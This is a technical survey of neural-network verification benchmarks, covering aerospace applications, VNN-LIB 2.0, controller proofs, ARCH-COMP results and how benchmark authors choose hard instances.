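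In an earlier project, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, applied the verifier Venus to two other Boeing systems. They looked for conditions under which the systems operate safely, and for counterexamples where they could not guarantee safety. The talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses a network that estimates braking distance to teach certification methods. Some of these methods address properties, such as monotonicity, that compare several runs of a network.

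Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used the verifier Marabou on networks that detect faults in satellite components. They measured how much the input can change before the output becomes unstable, instead of choosing an epsilon in advance and checking whether the network is robust. An engineer can compare the result with the sensor's known noise.

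| Application | Status of the network | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Collins, remaining useful life | use case for future avionics | public, with networks and test data |
| Collins, cruising altitude | means of compliance agreed with the FAA | no formal specification known |
| Boeing, collision avoidance | demonstration | examples public |
| Boeing, two other systems | use in service unknown | safety conditions in a research study |
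| Airbus, ACAS Xu | research prototype | agreement with the standard's tables |
| Thales, satellite faults | proposed for use on board | local robustness, with epsilon measured |
| Aircraft braking distance | teaching example, use in service unknown | safety properties |

None of these is a documented case of a network in service with a formally verified specification. This is weak evidence that no such network exists, since a company can run a verifier during development without telling anyone. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but an approval would not show that a network had been formally verified, because an applicant can obtain one without a formal proof.

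Even so, the competition has some influence on industry. In a list of techniques for trustworthy machine learning, Cofer names α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou, VeriNet and other leading tools from VNN-COMP. An aerospace company that chooses a verifier by its competition score benefits when the benchmarks resemble its own problems.

### Why real specifications are hard to find

Commercial and regulatory privacy is part of the explanation. Companies negotiate the approval of new techniques with an authority case by case, and competitors may never see the details. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. But privacy cannot explain everything, because a company can share a realistic problem if it wants to, as Collins did when it released its trained networks, test data and properties.

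Many formal specifications may not exist. In conventional development, engineers write down what each component must do and then program it. With machine learning, Bezzecchi and colleagues write, the intended behaviour "emerges implicitly from training". Engineers still write requirements, but usually for the larger system. SAE International and EUROCAE say that in the draft standard, system-level requirements guide the performance, the data and the development process. Their approach to safety relies on performance thresholds and acceptable errors.

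For the bearing, a system requirement might be that maintenance staff receive a warning before at least 99.9% of failures. This depends on the sensors, the network, the warning threshold and how often someone reads the data, so no condition on the network alone captures the whole requirement. The requirement is also statistical, like the goal of reducing near collisions between aircraft. A team could meet the 99.9% target with a network that violates many local robustness properties, and satisfying all of them would not guarantee meeting it.

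Sometimes nobody knows how to write an exact requirement, as with the image classifiers. Cofer sees the same problem in aircraft that use cameras, for example to recognise a runway. When a network replaces an existing method, such as one for choosing a cruising altitude, the old method can serve as the specification. The tables served this purpose for ACAS Xu.

The remaining-life estimator falls between these extremes. Engineers have no formula for converting sensor readings into a bearing's exact failure date, but they know that more wear should not lengthen the estimated life, and that readings from a nearly new part should not produce an estimate of a few hours. These are meaningful properties for a verifier to prove, even though the full requirement still has to be assessed statistically.

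## Databases, power grids and controllers: applications rewritten to fit the tools

Collins's bearing networks already had the form that verifiers accept: a single network of ReLUs, with limits on its inputs and its output. Many other applications use several networks together, or have requirements involving formulas that the file format cannot express, so whoever turns them into a benchmark has to rewrite them. Some rewritings preserve the original question exactly, but others replace it with a similar one, and the resulting proof may not cover the original system.

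### Networks inside computer systems

A database index gives the storage position of each record, so the database doesn't have to search everything. A learned index replaces the usual search tree with neural networks that predict the position from the record's key, such as a customer number. In the original design, the networks themselves form a tree, and the top network uses the key to select which smaller network makes the prediction. The prediction must never be off by more than a fixed amount, so that the database only has to search a short stretch around it.

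*NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) includes benchmarks built from this and five other uses of networks in computer systems. Verifiers could not handle the switch between networks, so Lin and colleagues trained one larger network on 150,000 keys to replace the whole tree.

A proof about the larger network does not cover the tree, because the two compute different functions. Even if both learned the keys well, their worst errors can differ in size and occur at different keys. Counterexamples do not necessarily apply to the tree either, and Lin and colleagues warn that a violation in their retrained networks does not imply that the original system is unsafe. A developer could deploy the single network, but it takes more computation and is harder to train than the tree.

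Three other requirements did not fit the usual pattern of one condition on the input and one on the output.

| Application | Original requirement | Rewriting | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality estimation (how many rows a database query will return) | A wider query never gets a smaller estimate | Two copies of the network side by side, with the difference between their estimates as the output | The original requirement, for the range of queries checked |
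| Congestion control (how fast to send data over the internet) | When the connection improves, the sending rate eventually rises | A chain of k copies, each passing its output to the next | The rate rises after k steps, which is more than the requirement demands |
| Bloom filter (whether an item belongs to a set) | Error rates stay below a limit | A map divided into 10,000 equal units, each checked separately | A minimum for the share of the map that is free of errors |

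The doubled network preserves the original property but is harder to verify. On the video-streaming networks, α,β-CROWN took 35% to 47% longer for monotonicity than for simpler properties. A proof on the chain establishes the original property, but a failure doesn't refute it, because a network that fails to raise the rate after k steps might still raise it later. The Bloom filter count is conservative, since a unit where the proof fails may be mostly free of errors. However, it measures area, and queries are not spread evenly across a map.

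VNN-COMP uses 11 networks from this collection, for learned indexes, cardinality estimation and video streaming. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. No other tool proved more than 37. Because every property holds, the benchmark cannot reveal whether a tool would wrongly report "holds" for a false property.

The applications are realistic, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are not widely deployed, largely because developers cannot tell what the networks have learned. Lin and colleagues wrote the properties from their own understanding of each system, borrowing some from earlier verification research, and describe many of them as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". Some would still matter to an operator. For example, users of a shared computing cluster should not be able to get a job scheduled earlier by requesting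 more resources.

### Formulas moved into the network

Operators of a power grid have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand. The underlying optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, is slow to solve exactly, so the proposers of ML4ACOPF trained a network to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid. A prediction is useful only if it respects the physics and the equipment. In a simplified model, the power that flows along a line from point i to point j is

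p = g vᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ(g cos θ + b sin θ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the voltages at the two ends, θ is the difference between their phase angles, and g and b are constants of the line. One requirement is that p stays within the line's limits. The others are that generators and voltages stay within theirs, and that the power at each point balances.

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no sine or cosine, so the proposers added a second part to the network that computes how much each constraint is violated. If a line is limited to 100 megawatts and the predicted settings would send 103 through it, this part outputs 3. The property then only has to require the output to stay below a tolerance.

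If the attached formulas are correct, a proof about the rewritten network also covers the original predictor. But the specification file now contains only a limit on a number, because the physics has moved into the network file. An error in the formulas would be easy to miss, and the verifier would then prove the wrong requirement. The rewriting also excludes tools that cannot bound sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances and Vibecheck 66, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, settled only 40. None of the properties concerns cost, so a network could satisfy them all with needlessly expensive settings.

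LinearizeNN comes from research on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. To analyse the aircraft and its controller together, the Stony Brook team replaced the controller f with simple linear formulas, each for one region of inputs and with a margin of error. The verifier has to confirm the margins:

for all x in the region, Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where A and b define the linear formula, and l and u are the lower and upper margins. Here the limits on the output depend on the input, which the team could not express in VNN-LIB. They therefore added a skip connection, which carries x past the network's layers to the end, and a linear layer that works out f(x) − Ax − b. The property becomes that this difference lies between l and u, which is exactly the original question.

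The difference is harder to bound than either of its parts. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the network's output f(x) is almost exactly 2x + 1. Both then range from about 1 to 3, so interval bounds put their difference between about −2 and 2, although it is close to zero. A verifier has to track how both parts depend on x. SuperSimple, which does this but never splits the problem into cases, solved 15 of the 60 instances.

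Nine tools received full marks on LinearizeNN, including SobolBox, which samples the network at many points and never proves anything. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. These answers earned the same points as proofs because no competing tool found a counterexample.

The source of LinearizeNN's images is a more important difference from the real task than the skip connection. The controller steers by camera images, but the benchmark joins it to a generator that produces the images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only images that the generator can produce. The proofs about slanted digits in Dist Shift have the same limit.

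### VNN-LIB and its second version

The doubled networks, the attached formulas and the skip connection all work around limits of VNN-LIB 1.0, which allows only one network with one input and one output and cannot refer to hidden layers. Roy and colleagues object to merging several networks into one file because verifiers can no longer share bounds between copies and because the merged file is not the one people deploy.

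Version 1.0 also has no formal syntax or semantics. Because developers had no agreed syntax, they wrote verifiers that accept mutually incompatible variants of the format. The lack of a formal semantics means that the exact mathematical problem a file represents is undefined, including whether its numbers are real or floating-point, so nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem.

It is unclear how much arithmetic the earlier version allowed. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express, but Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations. In practice, benchmark authors could rely only on what most tools could read.

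Roy and colleagues' version 2.0 has a formal syntax and adds several features:

- A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and conditions can combine them.
- It can declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The verifier can then reuse bounds from one for the other.
- Conditions can refer to hidden layers.
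- Every variable has a number type. An author who chooses "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding errors.

Defining the semantics of VNN-LIB was difficult because the standard depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic operation of image networks, only as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues therefore listed what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The definition is rigorous, but a complete proof about a real network file still needs a formal definition of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for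 safety-related uses, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

Version 2.0 makes several of the rewritings unnecessary. An author can now compare f(x) with Ax + b directly, or state monotonicity using two copies of a network. In principle, even the original learned index could be verified. For each of the smaller networks, a file could specify a search for a key that makes the top network choose that smaller network and for which the smaller network's prediction is too far off. If no such key exists for any of them, the whole tree meets the requirement. This would take many separate queries, but it would check the system that its designers proposed. ML4ACOPF still needs its attached formulas, because the only arithmetic version 2.0 supports is addition, subtraction and multiplication.

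All 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, and four had only that version. Ready-made parsers in several programming languages helped the format spread this quickly in the year of its release. The new format changed little in the regular track, because every benchmark there also exists in version 1.0, which tools could use instead. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

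The four benchmarks that exist only in the new format test its features better, but their results show more about which tools can read the format than about how well those tools prove properties. All 50 properties in the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark are violated, as are all 50 in the Smart Turn benchmark, so tools only had to find counterexamples. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored any points on Smart Turn. The benchmark that compares ACAS Xu networks was more demanding. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its properties and found counterexamples to the other four, while PyRAT proved 40 and Vibecheck 34.

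### Writing properties in a higher-level language

Anyone writing a VNN-LIB file still has to negate the property by hand and write out every number, and cannot refer to a data set or define a condition once and reuse it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages that remove these limitations and translate the specification for a verifier. The group includes developers of both languages.

Vehicle, which Daggitt and colleagues used for the car in a crosswind, lets users write "for all" directly and build larger definitions from smaller ones. A robustness specification for digits can define a valid image as one whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1, define what it means for the network to assign a label, and require robustness for every image in a named file. The sizes of images and outputs are part of their types, so Vehicle detects an image of the wrong size before verification begins.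 Vehicle can also export a proved property to Agda, where users can include it in a proof about the whole system.

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA, builds on WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs. It can also handle several networks and connect to data sets. It works with far more verifiers than Vehicle and can use several on one problem, but its type system is weaker and cannot check sizes as Vehicle's does.

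For monotonicity, an author could state the requirement once and let the software copy the networks, which would avoid mistakes in rewriting it by hand. However, both languages still depend on the underlying verifier, so neither helps if no verifier can handle an operation. Authors must also still decide what to require, and several of the NN4Sys properties were open to debate before anyone translated them.

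### Controllers and one-step proofs

For some controllers, the requirement can be stated precisely in mathematics. Let x be the state of a machine, such as its position and speed. If the network π chooses the control action and g describes the physics, the next state is g(x, π(x)). An engineer may want the machine to settle at a target or just to stay out of danger, and conditions on a single step are enough to guarantee either long-term goal.

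To prove that the machine settles, researchers look for a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink at every step:

V(g(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) whenever V(x) < c,

for some κ between 0 and 1. Here c sets the size of the region covered. A machine that starts inside the region stays there, because V never rises back to c, and after n steps V has shrunk by a factor of at least (1 − κ)ⁿ. With κ = 0.01, less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps. If the verifier examines only a limited range of states, it must also show that no step leaves that range.

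To prove that the machine stays out of danger, researchers look for a set S of states that contains no dangerous ones and has the property

if x is in S, then g(x, π(x)) is in S.

This is called forward invariance. A machine that starts in S is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step, so the proof covers the controller's behaviour over unlimited time. Neither condition needs the arbitrary epsilon that a robustness property does. Someone still has to decide which states are dangerous and judge how accurately g describes the machine.

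LSNC-ReLU uses the Lyapunov condition for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The real equations of motion contain the sine and cosine of the drone's tilt. The α,β-CROWN team replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the physics, so that the whole problem contains no nonlinear function except the ReLU. A proof then applies to an imitation of the drone. To carry it over to the real equations, one would have to know the largest possible error δ in the predicted next state, and how steep V is. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

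V(true next state) ≤ V(predicted next state) + Lδ,

so V must shrink by more than Lδ in the imitation to be sure of shrinking in reality. That is impossible very near the target, where V itself is smaller than Lδ. The best that such a proof can offer is that the drone reaches a small zone around the target and stays near it. The team's benchmark description gives no value for δ.

Each of the 80 instances covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so the proofs show that V behaves well only in particular rings, which may not cover the whole region. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 instances and found counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any, although the network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The equations were simplified to leave only ReLUs, which nearly every verifier supports. That looks less worthwhile given that the two tools that succeeded can also handle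 the sines and cosines in ML4ACOPF. A version with the real equations would have tested them better.

The cersyve benchmark checks that a set of states S is forward invariant and contains no dangerous states. A network called a safety certificate defines S. For each control task, the benchmark combines the certificate, the controller, the physics and the safety limits into a single network. Some tasks involve nonlinear systems, but the combined networks contain only ReLUs, so here too the physics must be partly an approximation. The verifier has to check the whole bounded range of states, not a small region around one example.

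Each task comes with two certificates, one from initial training and one that the proposers then improved. In 2026, six of the 12 instances held and six were violated, presumably because the improved certificates are valid and the initial ones are not. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the instances that held. The requirements did not come from anyone with a real machine to control, but an engineer who designed a controller by this method would need to prove exactly these conditions.

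### Following the system through time

Training a valid certificate can be difficult. The alternative is to start with a set of possible states and calculate where the system can go. The tool bounds the controller's output over the whole set, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could reach before the controller's next decision. That enclosure becomes the starting set for the next round. Each round adds some states the real system cannot reach, and after many rounds the enclosure may be too large for the tool to prove anything.

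*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 systems of this kind. CROWN-Reach extends the methods of α,β-CROWN, so progress in verifying single networks also helps to verify these systems.

| System | Requirement | Time covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | holds |
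| Cart with a rotating weight | stay in a range or reach a target | 20 s or 5 s | holds for all three controllers |
| Simple car | reach a target | 10 s | holds |
| VerticalCAS | keep 100 feet above or below another aircraft | 10 s | 3 of 8 cases hold, 5 violated |
| Single pendulum | keep the angle in a range | 1 s | holds |
| Double pendulum | keep angles and speeds in a range | 1 s or 0.4 s | holds for one controller, violated for the other |
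| Airplane | keep position and angles in a range | 2 s | violated |
| Rotating body | avoid a set of states | 3 s | holds |
| Quadrotor drone | reach a height and stay there | 5 s | holds |
| Spacecraft docking | keep to a speed limit that depends on distance | 40 s | unsettled |
| Robot navigation | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s | holds for both controllers |
| Pole on a cart | balance the pole | 10 s | settled only for a smaller starting set |

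In the cruise-control problem, the lead car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and begins to brake. All four tools proved in under four seconds that the car behind keeps its distance. But the proof covers only the first five seconds, after which the lead car is still braking and moving at about 23 metres per second. This approach generally covers only a finite time, which is a weakness compared with certificates.

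VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, whereas the ACAS Xu networks advise turns. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards its height at one of four speeds, up to 28.5 feet per second. The model limits the pilot's acceleration to a third of gravity. Even if the pilot pulls up that hard immediately, an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second from the smallest starting gap is only 93 feet above the other one after two seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, the gap shrinks to just under 100 feet. No controller could satisfy the property in these cases, which account for four of the five violations. The aircraft are also still 23 seconds from meeting horizontally after those two seconds, so being at a similar height is not yet a near collision. The violations therefore reflect the choice of property more than the behaviour of the network.

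Spacecraft docking has remained unsolved for another year. A spacecraft at distance d metres may move at no more than 0.2 + 0.00205d metres per second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting states probably contribute, since the fastest and closest one moves at 0.396 metres per second, just under its limit of 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Even a full proof would cover only 40 seconds. A spacecraft that obeys the limit travels at most about 20 metres in that time, and it starts at least 99 metres from its destination.

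The pole on a cart is instead hard because its controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and the errors build up. CORA proved the property only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make such proofs much easier. For the navigating robot, CORA needed 2.3 seconds with a controller trained this way and 412 seconds with a conventionally trained one.

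These systems are far from machines in service. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The airplane model sets mass, moments of inertia and gravity to 1 and includes the aerodynamic forces in the control forces. VerticalCAS, a research version of an aircraft system, is the closest to a real product. Sasaki and colleagues describe none of the controllers as deployed and call for larger networks and more detailed physics.

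ARCH-COMP also has no counterpart to VNN-LIB. Its organisers share the equations as program code and the requirements in a plain text file, and each team adapts them to its own tool. For the single pendulum, adapting the problem changed the result. The benchmark's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so its developers changed the problem to match and found a violation.

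## Hard instances taken from trained networks

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGGNet16 benchmark, whose image classifier has 138 million parameters. The drone benchmark LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Network size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. To choose difficult instances, a benchmark author needs a better guide and a definition of "difficult".

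### Three meanings of "hard"

An instance may be hard for one tool, hard for every current tool, or inherently hard, meaning that no verifier could ever settle it quickly. Benchmark authors usually measure difficulty by running time, so their results depend on the hardware and the time limit. The CORA benchmark allows an average of 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification. ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds, and candidate instances for a new 2026 benchmark were tested with a limit of 1,000 seconds. An instance that takes five minutes to verify would time out under the 116-second limit but be solved under the 1,000-second one.

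Inherent hardness is difficult even to define for a single instance. NP-completeness describes how the work grows across a family of problems. A program that prints the right answer solves any one instance immediately, so a useful definition has to restrict the solution method.

Branch and bound suggests one such restriction. Its successive splits form what *Learning to Split* (2025) calls a splitting tree. For a given way of computing bounds, every property that holds has a smallest possible tree. The size of that tree is a feature of the instance, but it changes with tighter bounds. Finding the smallest tree is also impractical, because a verifier can split on the ReLUs in so many orders.

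### Changing one factor at a time

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) used the PCAMNIST collection of networks to separate the causes of difficulty. These networks decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from its principal components, numbers that summarise the main ways in which the images differ. The researchers could choose the number of inputs by keeping more or fewer components.

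Each property has the form

for all x in the allowed range, f_odd(x) − f_even(x) ≤ c.

The margin is c minus the largest difference the network can produce, so changing c changes the margin without changing the network. A negative margin means the property is violated. The researchers started from a network that had 10 inputs, four layers of 25 ReLUs and a margin of 1,000, then varied one factor at a time.

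| Factor | Values tried | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 5 to 784 | longer with more inputs |
| ReLUs in each layer | 10 to 100 | longer in wider networks |
| Number of layers | 2 to 7 | no finding reported |
| Margin | 1 to 10,000, positive and negative | longest near zero |

The collection was difficult for its time. No method solved more than half of it, with two hours for each property.

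The toy network from the start, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), has a highest output of 0.5 and shows how a small margin between that value and the threshold can make verification harder. Interval bounds with repeated halving of the input range need six pieces to verify a threshold of 0.6, nine for 0.51 and 12 for 0.501. For a threshold of exactly 0.5, the property still holds, but the verifier never finishes, because the upper bound on the piece that starts at x = 0.5 stays slightly above 0.5 however small the piece is.

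Small negative margins make counterexamples rare. If the threshold is 0.49, only inputs between 0.49 and 0.51 break the property, which is 1% of the allowed range. At 0.499, the share is 0.1%. Large networks have many more inputs and can come close to the threshold in many places, so the verification work can grow much faster than in this example.

However, the effect of the margin depends on the method. The triangle relaxation with one split on the ReLU r proves all of these thresholds, including 0.5, with two cases, so the margin that makes interval bounds fail does not affect it.

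In the PCAMNIST experiments, all the methods slowed down in similar ways as the factors changed. Bunel and colleagues thought this seemed to show that hard properties are "intrinsically hard and not just hard for a specific solver". By 2020, they reported the trend for "almost all methods", because the mixed integer programming method behaved inconsistently. They suspected that Gurobi, the commercial optimiser behind it, switches strategies as the problem size changes. The evidence is also limited because the collection's 27 problems use only 15 separately trained networks, as the margin can be changed without retraining.

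Most of the methods used Ehlers's triangle relaxation in some form, so the trend they share may reflect the limits of that relaxation as well as the nature of the problems.

### Where the tools disagree

Other experiments in the 2020 paper fit the idea of intrinsic hardness less well. On a small digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues compared mixed integer programming with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound method that scores each ReLU by how much splitting on it should help. BaBSR was much faster on easy properties but did slightly worse on the hardest ones, probably because its scores become unreliable after many splits. On a larger classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR did better throughout. Each linear program took so long that BaBSR made at least ten times fewer splits within the time limit, so its scores probably stayed useful.

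BaBSR also did badly on TwinStream, whose layers contain many closely related ReLUs. Fixing one as active or inactive often settles several others, but BaBSR scores each ReLU separately. A tool's performance can also depend on whether the property holds. In the earlier experiments on ACAS, Ehlers's tool Planet solved none of the violated properties, while the new branch-and-bound methods solved them very efficiently.

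The running times that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026 allow a comparison of ACT and CORA on identical instances. The first 45 ACAS Xu instances appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Eight of the ten that took ACT longest are also among CORA's ten slowest, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the instances themselves. But the agreement is far from complete, for example on three of the instances.

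| Running time in seconds | Instance 17 | Instance 35 | Instance 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1.93 | 2.12 | 1.82 |
| nnenum | 77.5 | 38.9 | 2.13 |
| ACT | 14.7 | 99.3 | 12.1 |
| Bright | 17.4 | 21.0 | 50.2 |
| NNV | 35.0 | 64.8 | no answer |

Instance 17 is harder than instance 35 for nnenum but much easier for ACT. NNV did not solve instance 45, which is trivial for nnenum. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 instances, so none of them is inherently slow to verify.

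New techniques also change which instances are hard. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the verifier NeuralSAT to look for stable ReLUs throughout the search. In a small example with four ReLUs, a quick calculation puts the input of one between −0.16 and 0.9, so it looks unstable and the verifier might have to split on it. A linear program then raises the lower limit to 0, which shows that the ReLU copies its input. That leaves at most eight patterns to check instead of 16.

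The extended tool, VeriStable, repeats this check after each split, because a ReLU that is unstable over the whole input set may be stable in one of the resulting cases. It also searches several cases in parallel and sometimes restarts the search while keeping what it has learned. With all these changes, it solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. The number of ReLUs that a verifier has to split on depends both on the instance and on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

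In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN describe a comparable advance that can cut running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half. A benchmark that is hard for all current tools may therefore stop being hard within a year or two, even if its networks and properties stay the same.

### Filtering out the easy instances

Many images in a standard test set give easy instances, so benchmark designers often filter them out. They first run an attack on each image and drop the instance if the attack finds a counterexample. They then compute bounds with a fast method and drop the instance if the bounds prove the property. They sample the benchmark from the remaining instances.

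On the toy network, this filter would remove almost every threshold below 0.5, because an attack easily finds counterexamples. Linear bounds would remove every threshold from 0.75 upwards. Nearly all the remaining properties hold, with margins of less than 0.25. With interval bounds instead of linear bounds, thresholds from 0.75 up to 1 would also remain, so the choice of fast method determines which instances count as hard. Instances that survive the filter may still be easy for a better tool. The triangle relaxation with one split proves every remaining property that holds.

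The α,β-CROWN team filtered its vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, by removing images where an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded and images that a basic version of CROWN, the method underlying its own verifier, could easily prove. It then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each of two networks. In 2026, no tool reported a counterexample for any of these 200 instances, so a program that printed "holds" every time without opening the network file would have received full marks, as ACT did.

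ACT's 200 answers may be unreliable. On Dist Shift, which has eight violated instances, ACT found one counterexample and gave seven wrong answers. The α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that its ViT benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because the filter removed most of the violated instances.

For CIFAR-100, the same team removed only the images that CROWN could verify, and deliberately kept about 18% of instances with counterexamples. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so a tool that always prints "holds" loses points overall if other tools find violations in more than one instance in 16. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 33 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, so such a tool would have scored far below zero. But SuperSimple's basic attack also found all 33, so these counterexamples are easy to find. They would reveal obvious errors in a tool but perhaps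 not subtle ones.

Filtering with CROWN also removes the instances that are easiest for α,β-CROWN. Some of them may be hard for tools that use different methods, so the benchmark can't show α,β-CROWN's advantage there. The filter also reflects the methods available when it was applied. The CIFAR-100 benchmark dates from 2022, and by 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 instances that had survived.

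### What certified training leaves unsettled

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with certified training, which makes networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (5%) timed out. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

Kaulen trained a standard and a wider network for each combination of image dataset and epsilon. The table's last column adds timeouts to the share of images proved robust, since any image that timed out might also be robust.

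| Images and epsilon | Network | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
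| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the results do not show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's proved share is almost six percentage points larger, but the wide one could still be more robust. Kaulen argues that improvements in certified training have limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time. This is a real need for better verifiers, but it comes from people who train robust networks rather than from the operator of a particular system.

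The table also shows that a larger epsilon does not always make verification harder. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255. These are different networks, and training for a larger epsilon probably produces simpler behaviour that is easier to bound. It also lowers accuracy from about 84% to about 57%.

For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen sorted the instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and sampled from each group.

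| Time taken by α,β-CROWN | Sampled per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

This approach gives a wider range of difficulty than the usual filter and does not deliberately remove violated properties. It also makes the benchmark much harder than the original collection, because timeouts make up 30% of the instances instead of 5%. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the original properties, but it solved 38 of the 60 instances (63%) in the competition, where the time limit was also shorter, averaging six minutes. Neither percentage alone measures how well the verifier works on certified networks.

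Sampling instances by one tool's running time puts that tool at a disadvantage, because an instance on which α,β-CROWN happened to be slow might be quick for a tool that splits cases in a different order. α,β-CROWN still came first, ahead of Vibecheck with 33. Among the lower-ranked tools, NeuralSAT found 16 proofs but only four counterexamples, while PyRAT found six proofs and ten counterexamples. A developer who needs proofs would therefore rank these two tools differently from one who wants to find faults.

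### Making an easy instance harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University create difficult instances from existing ones instead of searching for them. They argue that many benchmarks no longer evaluate modern verifiers well, because the instances are often too easy or too hard. Their program ReluSplitter takes a network and a property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable ReLUs unstable.

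A single ReLU is enough to show how such a change can work. Suppose its input z always lies between 2 and 6 within the allowed input set. The ReLU is stable and simply passes z on. For every number z, however,

z = 4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z).

If z is 5, the right-hand side is 4 + 1 − 0 = 5. If z is 3, it is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. Someone can therefore insert an extra layer that calculates z this way before passing it to the original ReLU. The network's function stays the same, apart from possible rounding errors.

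The two additional ReLUs both have inputs between −2 and 2, so they are unstable. At z = 4, the triangle relaxation allows each of them to output anything from 0 to 1, although the true value is 0. The reconstructed z can then be anywhere from 3 to 5, whereas the verifier previously had its exact value. A verifier can remove this error by considering values of z below and above 4 separately. But if ReluSplitter alters ten ReLUs in a similar way, there may be as many as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of cases.

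This reverses earlier work, described by Duong and colleagues, that made verification easier by training networks to have more stable ReLUs or by replacing stable ReLUs with linear functions. ReluSplitter's altered network has the same accuracy, counterexamples and margin as the original, so any increase in running time comes from how the network represents its function. This is a strong argument that the difficulty of verification doesn't depend only on the function and the property.

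The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP includes both original and altered networks. Li and Nguyen took the originals from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and a set of digit classifiers, and allowed three times as long for the altered copies. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, so the changes did not prevent the best tools from finishing within the time allowed. Because these totals combine originals and copies, they do not measure how much longer the copies took.

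### Artificial difficulty and applications

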